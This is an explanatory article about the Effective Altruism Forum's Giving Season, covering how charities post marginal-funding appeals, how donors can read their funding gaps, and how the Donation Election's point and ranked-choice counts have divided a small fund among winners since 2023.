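# Giving Season on the Effective Altruism Forum, with Marginal Funding Week and the Donation Election

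## What Giving Season is and how the programme is arranged

Giving Season is a programme of fundraising events on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs the Forum, first held it in November and December 2023 and has repeated it at the end of each year since. It has two main events. In Marginal Funding Week, charities and research groups post what they would do with extra money. In the Donation Election, Forum users vote on how to divide a shared pot, the Donation Election Fund, among three winners. CEA also runs smaller events in which people debate funding in general, explain why they give, or announce that they have finished donating for the year.

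Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. They disagree a good deal about what those ways are. Some give to health charities in poor countries, some to farm animal welfare, and some to research meant to prevent disasters, including those caused by advanced AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children, through GiveWell, an organisation that researches and recommends charities. The figure is GiveWell's own estimate. Olvera, who attended the movement's 2017 conference in California, complains that the public now knows the movement mainly for predictions of AI catastrophe that many members do not share. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its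 own story* (2026) mentions accusations of "cult-like behavior and alarmism".

The Forum is the movement's main public discussion site. Users post essays, questions and short notes, and readers vote them up or down. A post with a low score soon drops off the front page, so an organisation that wants donors to see its appeal has to interest other readers first.

### Why these donors ask about the next dollar

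A donor choosing today can fund only what a charity will do with money beyond what it already expects to receive. People in the effective altruism movement call this additional money a marginal donation. A charity's annual report, by contrast, covers what it did with all its money.

Suppose a charity expects $1 million this year and will use it to protect 200,000 people from malaria, at an average of $5 each. A donor then adds $10,000. If plenty of similar villages still need protection, the money protects another 2,000 people, in line with the average. If only remote villages remain, at $20 a person, it protects 500. If the first million has already paid for the staff and lorries, and each extra person costs only $2, it protects 5,000. If the charity has nobody free to organise more deliveries, the $10,000 stays in the bank and protects no one this year. In all four cases the charity's overall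 average stays within ten cents of $5, so a donor who looked only at that average could not tell which case applied.

A donor needs to know the charity's funding gap, which is the cost of its plans minus the money it has or expects, and what the extra money would be spent on. Past results still matter as evidence that the charity can carry out its plans. In 2025 the organisers opened a thread for short appeals, *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, and suggested what details to include. For example, an organisation that would hire an assistant should explain how much more productive the assistant would make the team and how that would affect its output.

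But suppose a large foundation would have covered the $10,000 if the donor had not. The charity then does the same work either way, and the real effect of the gift is to free $10,000 of the foundation's money for whatever it supports next. What would have happened without the gift is called the counterfactual. Abraham Rowe claims in the title of a post of 12 November 2025, collected in *Funding Strategy Week 2025*, that what a project's funding would otherwise have done often matters more than the project's overall cost-effectiveness.

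The difference between the average and the marginal dollar matters less to a funder that provides most of an organisation's budget, because its money supports most of the organisation's work as well as what the last dollars add. Few individual donors provide that large a share.

### The 2023 plan

Lizka Vaintrob organised the first season. CEA's October 2023 plan had three goals: good conversations about effective giving, money for promising projects that season, and more money for such projects in later years. The last goal was the vaguest. The idea was that making giving more prominent on the Forum would lead users to think harder about it and look for other ways to raise funds.

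The organisers presented the plan as an experiment. They marked all the dates as tentative and used a poll in the comments to ask readers whether they would put anything into a common fund. They would count it as good news if only a quarter said yes, because a great many people would see the real announcement and they cared about the number of donors, not the proportion. They acknowledged that anyone could skip the vote and donate directly to a charity, but argued that it would be interesting to see what the Forum chose and that an election would give people a reason to argue about cost-effectiveness in public.

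The organisers planned three theme weeks to supply material for that argument. The first, tentatively scheduled for 7 to 14 November, focused on effective giving, with question-and-answer sessions for fundraisers and for people who earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Marginal Funding Week came next, from 14 to 21 November. The third, from 21 to 28 November, was on estimating cost-effectiveness, and the organisers wanted rough numbers as well as careful ones. They reasoned that people who compare causes without any numbers tend not to address each other's points, while even a rough calculation contains an assumption that others can challenge. The season also had a debate week on where donations should go.

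On 14 November, in the middle of the first theme weeks, Lizka (2023) explained in *Donation Election* how the votes would be counted. Voting ran from 1 to 15 December, and the results came out on 24 December.

### How the calendar has changed

Toby Tremlett, CEA's product lead for the Forum, has organised the season since 2024. He also writes the movement's newsletter and moderates discussions. He had helped to promote the first election, and he did much of his later planning in public, in *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in December 2023. In September 2024 he asked there what users remembered from the first season and whether any of it had affected their donations. The thread now has only one reply, from a user who had liked the post on where CEA's own employees gave. CEA published a new version of that post in December.

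| Year | Before the vote | Voting | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Theme weeks from 7 November; debate week | 1 to 15 December | Results on 24 December |
| 2024 | Funding Strategy Week; Marginal Funding Week | Until 3 December | Pledge Highlight Week |
| 2025 | Funding Strategy Week, 10 to 16 November; Marginal Funding Week, 17 to 23 November | 24 November to 7 December | Winners on 10 December; "Why I donate" week, 8 to 14 December; donation banner, 15 December to the end of the year |

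Organisations have always made their appeals before the vote, so that voters can use recent information about what the money would do. In 2025 Tremlett required organisations to post during Marginal Funding Week in order to stand in the election.

The vote now ends earlier. Many people donate in the last days of December, often for tax reasons. Donors who wanted to see the winners before choosing a charity had three weeks left in the year in 2025, up from one in 2023.

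The stated purpose has also shifted a little. The 2023 plan put conversation first and did not include reaching new audiences among its goals. In *Giving Season 2025 Announcement*, Tremlett (2025) wrote that the events aimed at "eliciting more and better donations, as well as reaching new audiences". That year CEA made a page for the Marginal Funding Week posts, which it hoped to advertise to interested donors elsewhere, and its communications staff planned to share the season's best writing on social media.

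### Funding Strategy Week

Since 2024 the season has opened with a week on how money reaches good projects. CEA first called it "Funding Diversification Week", because the movement depended on one very large funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), but then changed the name to "Funding Strategy Week". *What I'd like to see during Funding Strategy Week* (2024) explains the change and gives examples of the posts the organisers had in mind under the old title. An organisation might describe how it raised money from other sources, or how pressure from a funder had distorted its mission. Someone might also work out how much concentrated funding increases the risk that organisations collapse. The organisers still wanted these posts, but they had decided the old name was too narrow for the questions they hoped people would take up.

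Many of the added questions would be familiar to someone with a few hundred dollars to give. The 2024 list in *Funding Strategy Week* includes whether to split a donation or give it all to one group, and whether to give now or invest the money and give later. It also includes whether small donors should back proven organisations, which a big foundation may already support, or look for unknown and underrated ones, including some that carry a risk to the donor's reputation. That last question follows from the reasoning about counterfactuals. If the foundation will fund the safe choices anyway, a small donor may do more good by funding what the foundation won't.

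In 2025 the organisers asked whether current funders distort the community's priorities, and whether donors should form more funding circles, groups in which they look for grants to make together. Hayley Clatterbuck asked during the week which disagreements would decide the choice between causes in 2026, and the post drew 32 comments. Another user posted updated historical data on the movement's funding. Posts like these are useful to donors who are still choosing a cause or deciding how much to hold back for later, though they seldom name a charity that needs money by January.

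### Pledges, personal stories and the banner

The events after the vote have less to do with choosing a charity. In 2024 CEA held Pledge Highlight Week, about public promises to donate a set share of one's income. Giving What We Can, which promotes such pledges, was also active at other times in the season. Its most useful post for an undecided donor was probably its 27 November assessment of the evaluators that other donors rely on to pick charities. *Giving Season 2024* lists that post, along with a question-and-answer session with the EA Animal Welfare Fund on 18 December, two weeks after the polls had closed. Tremlett had also looked for a panel of people who earn to give to answer questions, free to disagree with each other, because he thought the movement celebrated their work too little.

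"Why I donate" week took over this part of the calendar in 2025. *Why I Donate Week 2025* gives its purpose as making effective giving more visible and "socially normal". The theory is that people copy what they see others do, but most donors never mention their giving. Giving What We Can asked its members for "Why I pledge" posts, and Tremlett encouraged organisations to publish where their staff donated.

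The posts were personal, and some of the writers disagreed. Nick Laing, who works with the clinic charity One Day Health, wrote that he donates because he is a Christian and that nothing he has is really his own. Lorenzo Buonanno thinks of money as votes. He casts €1.70 worth for a slice of pizza for himself and $5.85 worth for an insecticide-treated bednet for a family in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the two discussed their views under one of Tremlett's posts, Buonanno said he sees money more as a tool to use than as a resource to share, though he feels responsible for using his to improve other people's lives. Laing agreed about the responsibility and saw little other difference between their views.

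Tremlett said that the posts meant a lot to him after growing up in "a deeply ironic and uncaring culture", and Laing had never seen so many heart-warming posts on the Forum. Their reactions are good evidence that the week changed the tone of the site for a few days. It is much harder to know whether the week made anybody donate, since the people most likely to write or read about giving on the Forum already give.

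From 15 December to the end of 2025, CEA ran a banner on the Forum's front page where users who had finished donating for the year could place a heart with a short comment. This let people who would never write a post show publicly that they had donated.

### The 2026 season

Funding Strategy Week returned in 2026. On 26 November Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, shared questions about AI safety grants for the week and linked to its discussion thread on the Forum. If he posted during the week, it took place more than a week later than in 2025. The last fully documented calendar is from 2025. As of 5 December 2026, the dates of the other 2026 events, any changes to the format, the candidates and the results are unconfirmed, but this does not suggest that CEA cancelled anything.

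Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises a worry close to the one that gave the week its first name, though the risk now comes from the AI industry. He asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years, and what would then happen to AI safety funding. Much of that funding comes from employees of those companies and from the OpenAI Foundation. Chen suspects that other major funders, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI. The movement could therefore have many donors and still depend on one industry. One commenter on his draft passed on an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another comment was that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be worth much less anyway if AI had stalled.

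## How an organisation asks for extra money in Marginal Funding Week

Any organisation working on a project it considers impactful can take part in Marginal Funding Week, whatever its cause or size. The organisers invite some organisations and, on the EA Forum's page for the week, ask others to message Tremlett. An organisation can write a full post and tag it, or leave a shorter answer in the shared thread, *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* Either option makes it eligible for the Donation Election.

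The organisers ask for the project's name, the writer's role in it, and how the project would probably use extra donations. They also ask for anything else that would help a reader judge what the money would change. They link to a short guide and the previous year's posts for writers who need a model.

Two organisations answered in the 2025 thread. New Incentives, which pays small sums to encourage childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria, was raising money to keep working in 11 states until early 2029 and reach about 1.8 million more infants. It did not give a total or a cost per infant, so a reader could not tell what $1,000 would add. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, gave the cost of training one more person.

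Most groups wrote full posts. The EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week (2025)* lists nearly 60, including one on biodiversity loss and one on replacing the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. *Meet the Candidates* (Tremlett and Valerie, 2025) condenses the appeals of the 48 groups in the Donation Election into a table. Eighteen worked on animal welfare, 17 on global health and three on AI safety. The other ten included groups working on other catastrophic risks, support for the effective altruism movement, and voting reform.

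Agnes Stenlund, Ollie Etherington and Will Howard of CEA designed the 2025 page for the posts so that people who don't use the Forum could navigate it. Tremlett hoped it would be "the page you can send to your Mum". The page made the posts easier to find, but the organisations still wrote mostly for Forum readers. The research group Rethink Priorities, for example, posted a report that takes 33 minutes to read.

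### What a donor can tell from an appeal

Appeals are easiest to follow when they give the price of something a donation would buy. Shrimp Welfare Project supplies stunners, machines that knock shrimps unconscious before slaughter. In Tremlett and Valerie's table, a stunner costs $50,000 and can affect 100 million or more shrimps a year, or at least 2,000 for each dollar. The charity's figure for its slaughter programme is lower, about 1,400 per dollar, perhaps because the programme also has to persuade producers to install the machines and check that they use them. A donor knows what the $50,000 would buy and can later ask whether it arrived, but can't tell from the price how much suffering a stunner prevents, or whether the charity is short of machines or of producers willing to take them.

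In the same appeal, Shrimp Welfare Project wrote that it had no funding gap and that its current income would keep its existing work going. It wanted another $5 million to $10 million for larger projects, which it thought could raise the number of shrimps it helps from 4.5 billion a year to more than 100 billion by 2030. If the new money paid for the whole increase, each dollar would help 7 to 14 times as many shrimps as a dollar does now. The charity hopes to cut the price of a stunner to $10,000, but that would explain at most a fivefold gain, so producers or other funders would probably have to pay for much of the rest. A donor can infer that the charity has ideas for spending more, but the 100 billion figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

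The Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations and makes grants, reported an $11.6 million funding gap for 2026 and published a three-year strategy with it. It had made 45 grants totalling $4.2 million so far in 2025 and planned another $2 million by the end of the year. One grant of $28,500 had helped to ban cages for 270,000 hens in Slovenia, at about 11 cents a hen. That is a very good result, but the fund chose it as an example, and other campaigners presumably contributed to the ban. Donors could see what kind of project their money would support, but the gap was nearly twice what the fund expected to grant in all of 2025, so they had to trust it to find many more good projects.

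The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bednets, had a much larger gap of $462 million for distributions from 2027 to 2029, more than any ordinary donor could fill. A net costs $2 and protects two people, but that price excludes delivery. By the figures in the candidate table, $175 million would protect 158 million people if partners paid for delivery, and only 70 million if AMF's donors also paid for it. The cost per person is therefore either $1.11 or $2.50. AMF said that it puts donations to work straight away and lets donors track their nets from the factory to the village. Donors can use the tracking to confirm that the nets arrived, but they can't tell from it whether another funder would have bought them.

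These three organisations later won the 2025 vote. Development Media International, which broadcasts health advice by radio, made the most useful appeal for donors who want to compare the average dollar with the marginal one. It estimates that its current campaigns save the life of a child under five for about $675. For 2026 it asked for $765,000 to cover all of Uganda and save at least 2,500 more children a year, or about $306 each. It also asked for $504,000 to save about 2,000 in Mozambique, or $252 each. Saving the extra lives costs less because the charity has already paid for staff and production systems, so new money goes on airtime and translation. These estimates all come from a model of how many deaths the broadcasts prevent. If the model overestimates that number, both the average and marginal costs per life are too low.

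### The AI safety appeals

The candidate table lists only three groups under AI safety, but several other candidates also work on it. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund makes grants on AI and nuclear weapons. Talos Network asked for money to place people in European AI policy. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) houses about 20 people at a time in Blackpool, England, while they do research, start projects or change careers. It planned to add an AI safety fellowship.

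| Organisation | Sum | What it would buy | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $40,800 per extra fellow | Two programmes of 120 fellows instead of 100; a third programme in the autumn; residencies for senior researchers | 446 alumni and more than 120 papers; 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety |
| Apart Research | $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the item | Places for new researchers, hackathons and staff | Participants' projects often become workshop papers |
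| CEEALAR | £30,000 for a roof; £330,000 in all | Repairs, residencies, a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, and two hackathons | 66 residents in 2025; testimonials; a reported 106% rise in productivity |
| Forethought | $3.9 million, or $2.4 million without expansion | About three more staff, and funding until June 2027 | Endorsements from Longview and Coefficient Giving |

MATS gives enough detail for a donor to work out the cost per person who goes on to work in AI safety. Adding 20 fellows to each of two programmes costs $1,632,000. If 80% of those 40 fellows go on to work in the field, the same share as among earlier alumni, that is 32 people at $51,000 each.

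This calculation assumes that $40,800 covers the whole cost of a fellow and that the extra fellows do as well as the ones MATS already accepts. If MATS is good at ranking applicants, the next 20 should be slightly weaker. The calculation also assumes that none of the 32 would have gone into AI safety without the fellowship, which is hard to believe of people who applied for it. If half would have found another way in, the price doubles to $102,000, and if three quarters would have, it rises to $204,000. MATS could help donors most by publishing what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected.

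Apart Research runs AI safety hackathons, short events in which teams build research projects, and helps the best participants develop their work into papers. A donor could pay $1,000 for one person to turn a hackathon idea into a publishable project, $5,000 to take someone as far as a conference paper, or $100,000 for an engineer to mentor researchers. A hackathon for more than 300 people costs $12,500, or about $42 per person. Each team also gets $400 of computing credits. With four people to a team, the credits would be worth $30,000, more than the hackathon's listed cost, so a partner presumably provides them. In that case, the $42 covers only Apart's own spending, and the full cost per person is higher.

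Forethought studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It was hiring and thought it might soon find more good researchers than it could pay. Its expansion plan would raise its yearly budget from $4.1 million to $5.1 million and add about three full-time staff, at roughly $320,000 each. Some of the extra money would go to fellowships, events and grants. Donors would find it harder to estimate the value of their donation than at MATS, because nobody has a good way to value a paper on AI-enabled coups or the governance of space.

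Amplify, which markets effective altruism and AI safety, said in the title of its post that it had money until January. A deadline like that gives donors a reason to act quickly, but a group can also be close to running out because its funders reviewed its work and decided not to give more.

CEEALAR's case drew the most revealing discussion. Its productivity figure compares how residents did there with how they would have done elsewhere, which is hard for anyone to know about themselves. When a reader asked for an actual success, CEEALAR named ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. The organisers of ML4Good's British project had met at CEEALAR's house, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. This example is better evidence than the productivity figure because other people can check it. CEEALAR planned to follow up with alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months, which should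 eventually produce more such evidence.

CEEALAR's new fellowship was partly a response to funders. CEEALAR explained that subsidised housing for "self-directed people" is vague and hard to evaluate, while a fellowship gives funders something concrete to measure. One commenter objected that the movement already had plenty of fellowships and lacked a place to work "without constantly performing for funders". The objection also applies to Marginal Funding Week, where organisations that can state the cost of a unit of their work have an advantage. An organisation that gives people time to think may change its plans to look more like them.

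Commenters also argued about whether the next dollar should go to MATS or to smaller groups like it. One believed that MATS had recently received a grant of more than $30 million, and so would benefit less from extra money than a new programme would. This commenter thought good small projects tend to be more cost-effective, but would have favoured MATS if it were struggling. Ryan Kidd of MATS welcomed more programmes like his and offered to help start one in Blackpool. The case for the smaller groups looks strong, provided that a donor can tell which of them are good.

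### What organisations mean by a gap

A funding gap should be the amount an organisation plans to spend minus the money it will already have. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for the movement's groups and services, set out this calculation. It wanted to make $2.8 million of grants in 2026, the same amount it had expected to make in 2025. It would have $0.9 million left at the end of 2025, so it needed another $1.9 million. Even donors who disagreed with the plan could see how large the gap was.

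Other groups count different things:

- ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after a global disaster, asked for about $400,000 on top of what it expected from major funders.
- Rethink Priorities had a core budget of $7.5 million and thought it could use $9.3 million well. The $1.8 million between them is room for new work, and the core programmes don't depend on it.
- Aquatic Life Institute reported a gap of $291,000, of which $150,000 would go into a reserve. A reserve can keep a charity alive through a bad year, but money in it doesn't help any fish in the meantime.
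- CEEALAR put its full 2026 budget at £270,000 and its gap at £330,000, which it described as about 90% of its projected budget. Adding the £30,000 roof to the budget still leaves £30,000 to explain. The larger sum may include savings for 2027, since CEEALAR wanted to extend its reserves from four months of spending to at least 18.

To find out which group needs money most, it is more useful to ask each one what it will cancel if the money doesn't come than to rank these funding gaps by size, which shows a donor very little.

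Donors also have to guess what other funders will do. Forethought was unusually direct about this. It said that Longview and Coefficient Giving had endorsed it and were recommending it to donors they knew, but that most of its private donors could not easily fill a gap of this size. It acknowledged that some of the information was new, so its existing donors might still give more. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, a Stanford group that studies how to reduce meat consumption, couldn't estimate its gap because a US government shutdown had delayed decisions on its grants.

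Funding gaps can change quickly. Malaria Consortium reported a $49 million gap in 2025, and during 2026 Coefficient Giving paid it $62.6 million to distribute nets in four Nigerian states (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That grant was for a particular campaign and may have left much of the original gap open. On 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures promised a further $2 billion for GiveWell's malaria grants in 2027 and 2028, two of the three years in AMF's gap. Reid doesn't name AMF as a recipient, and he still expects GiveWell to have more good opportunities than money. But a donor who paid in 2025 for nets to be distributed in 2028 may have paid for some that a large funder would otherwise have bought.

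Small donors can sometimes offer what a large funder can't. Some projects that Longview's fund supports need money from many people to show they are independent of their biggest backers. Matching offers are a weaker reason to give. The Center for Wild Animal Welfare, a new policy group, had a supporter who offered to match the next $60,000 it raised. If the supporter would have given the $60,000 anyway, a donor who gives $100 adds $100, not $200.

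### Who checks the figures

The organisations supply their own numbers, some of which are very hard to test. Sentinel, whose forecasters look for early signs of global catastrophes, estimated that full funding would let it reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) by 0.035 percentage points. Its range for each $1 million was 0.0027 to 0.072 points, so the top is about 27 times the bottom. Sentinel deserves credit for publishing the range, but it is still a guess about how often a small team would help prevent something that has never happened.

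Forum readers do some of the checking in the comments, but very unevenly. The Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on the welfare of insects and crustaceans, got 41 comments on its post. Thirteen posts in the Forum's list have none, including Apart's and a request from the health technology company Dimagi, which could use $4 million for newborn care in Uganda. Donors can't treat the lack of objections to those two posts as evidence that the figures are right.

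The organisers, Tremlett and Valerie, used GPT-5 to write the table summarising the candidates. They took responsibility for any mistakes and promised $10 to the Donation Election Fund for each person who found one. Someone found the first within two hours. Kidd earned the fund another $10 by pointing out that most of the work of the three groups listed under "AI governance" was not governance. The table still differs from the organisations' own posts in places. It gives AMF's immediate need as $286.76 million, while AMF's post describes the whole $462 million as immediate. It also says Arthropoda spends 80% of its budget on grants, while the foundation says more than 90%, which fits its figures of $160,000 in grants and $175,000 in total costs. The table is useful for finding candidates, but donors should read the original appeal before giving.

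Self-reported claims are a general problem in this kind of fundraising. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), posted on the Forum on 25 November, collects appeals from groups that campaign on AI. The groups wrote most of the summaries themselves, and Gates warned readers that nobody had independently verified the claims.

The appeals are mostly calm. In a comment on the EA Forum's *Donation Election 2025* page, one user thanked the organisations for "No guilt trips, no exploitative photos of people in distress" and said that pushy fundraising just made them feel bad. CEEALAR did warn that its original nineteenth-century roof was at risk of collapse, and it gave the cost of replacing it.

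## How the Donation Election divides its fund

The three winners of the Donation Election share the fund in proportion to their support in the final round of counting. The fund is tiny compared with the funding gaps described in the appeals, and it has shrunk every year.

| Year | Voters | Fund | Winners and sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities, $12,848; Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund, $11,351; Animal Welfare Fund, $10,657 |
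| 2024 | 485 | $25,599 | Rethink Priorities, $9,484; Animal Welfare Fund, $8,271; Shrimp Welfare Project, $7,844 |
| 2025 | 314 | $15,213 | Animal Welfare Fund, $6,694; Shrimp Welfare Project, $4,260; Against Malaria Foundation, $4,260 |

The 2024 figures include a correction that Tremlett (2024) made to *2024 Donation Election Results* a week after announcing the winners on 4 December. The organisers had miscalculated the match, and the correction raised all three sums. The 2025 sums are exactly 44, 28 and 28 per cent of the fund, so Shrimp Welfare Project and AMF either tied or had shares that rounded to the same percentage.

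### Where the money comes from

Donors pay into the fund through the donation site every.org, and CEA matches the first $5,000 dollar for dollar. Near the end of the 2024 election, CEA offered to match another $5,000 from its remaining events budget. On the Forum's page for that election, the organisers estimated a 20 per cent chance that donors would use up the second match. In 2025 there was one match of $5,000, which made up a third of the fund. The other $10,200 or so came from 44 donors, who gave an average of about $230.

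Donors receive small rewards but no extra votes. In *Donation Election Fund* (2025), Tremlett offered a badge for gifts above $10, a bad drawing of an animal of the donor's choice above $50, and a 3D-printed trophy above $500. In *Donation Election Fund Announcement* (2024), the top reward, for gifts above $750, was a linocut of the donor's pet or almost anything else except a human face.

Everyone also gets a reward if the fund reaches certain totals. In 2025 it reached $15,213, which was enough to let users choose the topic of a debate week (at $15,000) but far short of the $30,000 needed for a charity auction. The correction in 2024 took the fund past $25,000, and the reward was having Bulby, the site's mascot, burst out of its buttons.

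British donors can't claim Gift Aid, a tax relief that adds 25 per cent to a donation, when they give through every.org. The organisers accepted this so that a wider range of charities could be candidates.

### Who can stand and who can vote

In 2023 users nominated candidates from a fixed list of charities. Since 2024 a candidate has had to post during Marginal Funding Week and be a registered charity in the UK or a 501(c)(3), the US equivalent (*Giving Season 2024 Announcement*, 2024). An organisation can also stand if it has a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations on its behalf. The legal conditions exist because Effective Ventures, the charity that holds the fund, has to pass the money on to the winners. Tremlett explained in 2025 that the restriction was purely practical.

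Candidates from every cause compete in a single contest. In 2024 there were nearly 40, but the voting page at first showed each voter only a random 30 of them. Tremlett fixed the fault a day after voting opened and asked people to vote again.

Anyone who had a Forum account before that year's Giving Season announcement can vote. In 2025, the announcement came on 24 October. The rule stops people from opening new accounts to get extra votes, and it keeps out supporters who would join only to help a favourite charity.

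### The rule against asking for votes

A large charity could still email its supporters and ask the ones with old accounts to vote for it. In November 2024, after several organisations asked what they could do, Tremlett told them they could publicise the election and mention that they were candidates, but not ask for votes. He wanted the result to reflect what Forum users thought extra money would achieve at each charity, which is only loosely related to how many supporters the charity has.

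Users are welcome to argue for a candidate on the Forum. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, did so in 2024 with *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, and invited the moderators to delete the post if it broke the rules. She argued that her young organisation needed small donations more than its main rival, the Animal Welfare Fund, which would survive without them. Staff of candidate organisations can vote for their employers, but the organisers watch for large groups doing so and for other attempts to mobilise blocks of voters without persuading them.

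They reworded the rule in the EA Forum's 2025 voting guide to encourage people to share the election on social media. Two days before the 2025 vote closed, Tremlett acted on a tip from an anonymous user and cancelled some votes that broke the rule. He let the people who had cast them vote again, and the leaderboard changed slightly. He named nobody, and in *Donation Election Discussion Thread* (2025) he blamed himself for not reminding organisations that had joined late.

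The rule probably prevents the most blatant canvassing, but a charity that tells thousands of supporters it is a candidate can gain votes without asking for them. A frequent commenter called Jason raised this problem in Tremlett's *Donation Election Discussion Thread* (2024). He suggested checking whether users with a record of well-received posts had voted like everyone else. If they had, he would trust the result more as a guide to what the community thinks.

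### Points in 2023

In the first election, voters spread points over the candidates roughly as they would have divided the money. CEA scaled every ballot to the same total, added up the points and eliminated the candidate with the fewest. It then rescaled the ballots that had supported that candidate. For example, if a voter gave 60 points to A, 30 to B and 10 to C, and A were eliminated, the other two scores would become 75 and 25. If B were eliminated next, C would get all 100. CEA repeated this until three candidates remained, then divided the fund among them in proportion to their points.

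Some voters had given no points to any of the three winners. CEA treated them as if they had split their points equally among the three, which brought the three sums slightly closer together. These voters made up 27 per cent of the total, but leaving them out would have raised Rethink Priorities' share of the fund only from 37 per cent to about 38.

The organisers chose points because a ranking can't show whether a voter thinks one charity deserves slightly more than another or a hundred times more. But with points, supporting a second choice could hurt the first. One commenter gave an example in which A has 933 points from other voters, B has 977, C has 1,000 and D has 1,001. A voter who prefers A but also likes B gives A 60 points and B 40. A now has 993 and B has 1,017, so A is eliminated. If the voter had given B nothing, B would have been eliminated instead. A cautious voter could avoid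 this by giving nearly everything to one candidate, nearly all the rest to the next, and so on, but very few did. The typical voter supported three candidates and gave the favourite about twice as much as the runner-up.

### Rankings since 2024

In 2024 CEA switched to instant-runoff voting, which it calls ranked-choice voting. Voters rank as many candidates as they like, and each ballot counts for the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. In every round the candidate with the fewest ballots is eliminated, and its ballots move to each voter's next remaining choice. If candidates tie for last place, the system eliminates one of them at random. The count stops when three candidates remain, whereas a political election using this method continues until one candidate has a majority.

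Because a ballot supports only one candidate at a time, ranking a second choice can't hurt the first. Voters can also use their top rankings to send a message. In 2025 Jason put small global health groups first, knowing they would lose, and expected his ranking of the five or six serious contenders to decide where his vote ended up. Another voter, Tristan Katz, worried that such signalling would distort the outcome, but Jason's top choices shouldn't affect which of the contenders his vote helped.

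Transfers put Rethink Priorities first in the 2024 election. It had only 32 first choices, compared with 60 for Animal Welfare Fund, 44 for AMF, 43 for PauseAI US and 36 for Shrimp Welfare Project. When four candidates were left, Rethink Priorities had 106 ballots, Animal Welfare Fund 105 and Shrimp Welfare Project 100 (calculated from the final shares and the last transfer). AMF was then eliminated, and 27 of its ballots went to Rethink Priorities, 11 to Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to Shrimp Welfare Project, for final totals of 133, 116 and 110.

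Almost all of Rethink Priorities' lead therefore came from people who had preferred AMF. Jason had predicted this a few days before the vote closed. Rethink Priorities works on several causes, so it is a natural second choice for someone whose favourite in one cause has lost. A voter who cares mainly about human health could support it without choosing between two animal welfare organisations.

The final three candidates had 359 ballots, so each ballot directed about $71 of the fund. The other 126 voters had ranked none of the three, so their ballots had no effect on the split. Jason thought the last five candidates, which still included AMF for global health and PauseAI US for catastrophic risks, represented the voters better than the last three.

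### Voting with the score in view

Since 2024, a banner on the Forum has shown the leading candidates once 100 people have voted. Users can change their votes until the deadline, and the rules allow tactical voting. One commenter pointed out that the organisers would be unable to detect tactical votes.

Tactical voting mainly helps people whose favourite is already safe. In 2024, a supporter of Animal Welfare Fund who also liked AMF could have moved AMF to the top. This change would have cost Animal Welfare Fund about $71, but if enough people had made it, AMF would have received several thousand dollars and Shrimp Welfare Project nothing. The organisers don't want a rush of such changes in the last minutes, when nobody has time to discuss them, so they announce the closing day but keep the hour secret. Staff who know the hour promise not to vote after the previous evening.

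The leaderboard also saves voters work, but relying on it gives an advantage to candidates that do well early. In 2025 a voter called Benton had little time and considered only the top six candidates. Another, Jesper, picked six interesting groups by gut feeling, then added AMF and Animal Charity Evaluators after seeing the leaders. Aaron Bergman instead gave two AI models his values and a large collection of the appeals, and used their rankings only as a starting point.

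### The dispute over the count

Forum user Jonathan B has asked the organisers several times to drop instant-runoff voting. He objects that each round counts only the highest-ranked remaining candidate on each ballot and ignores the preferences below it. A candidate that almost everyone likes, but few people like best, can be eliminated early because its supporters have split their first choices among similar candidates.

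Jason suggested testing this on the 2024 ballots, which CEA had published without names. On 2 December 2025, Jonathan B posted a recount under Tremlett's announcement of that year's season. He compared the candidates two at a time, using every preference on the ballots. Shrimp Welfare Project was the pairwise winner, meaning that it beat every other candidate head to head. It beat Rethink Priorities by 50.3 to 49.7 per cent and Animal Welfare Fund by 50.9 to 49.1.

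So three reasonable ways of reading the same ballots put three different organisations first:

- With three candidates left, Rethink Priorities led.
- If the count had continued to a single winner, Shrimp Welfare Project would have gone out next. Most of its ballots would have passed to Animal Welfare Fund, which would have won.
- In head-to-head comparisons, Shrimp Welfare Project won.

Shrimp Welfare Project is a good example of the kind of candidate Jonathan B worries about. More people ranked it than ranked either of the other winners, and it was the most common second and third choice, but those rankings counted only after a voter's earlier choices had been eliminated. Its lead over Rethink Priorities was only two or three voters, though, which is too few to conclude that the Forum clearly wanted shrimps to come first.

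The recount also produced the same three winners. Rethink Priorities, the weakest of them in the head-to-head comparisons, still beat Wild Animal Initiative by 54.9 to 45.1 per cent. Jonathan B proposed a new split based on the pairwise margins, which would have given each organisation almost exactly a third. It would have taken $994 from Rethink Priorities and given $792 of that to Shrimp Welfare Project and $202 to Animal Welfare Fund. In 2023, the organisers had roughly converted the points into rankings, and the winners stayed the same. Stopping at three winners makes the method much safer, because a popular candidate can do badly in the final rounds and still receive money.

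Jason replied that the election's purpose differed from a political election's. He said that getting people to discuss their choices and finding out what the community prefers probably mattered more than dividing a small fund, and that a running score people could respond to helped the discussion. Jonathan B agreed that choosing three winners was arbitrary, but thought counting everyone's preferences was still better than discarding some of them.

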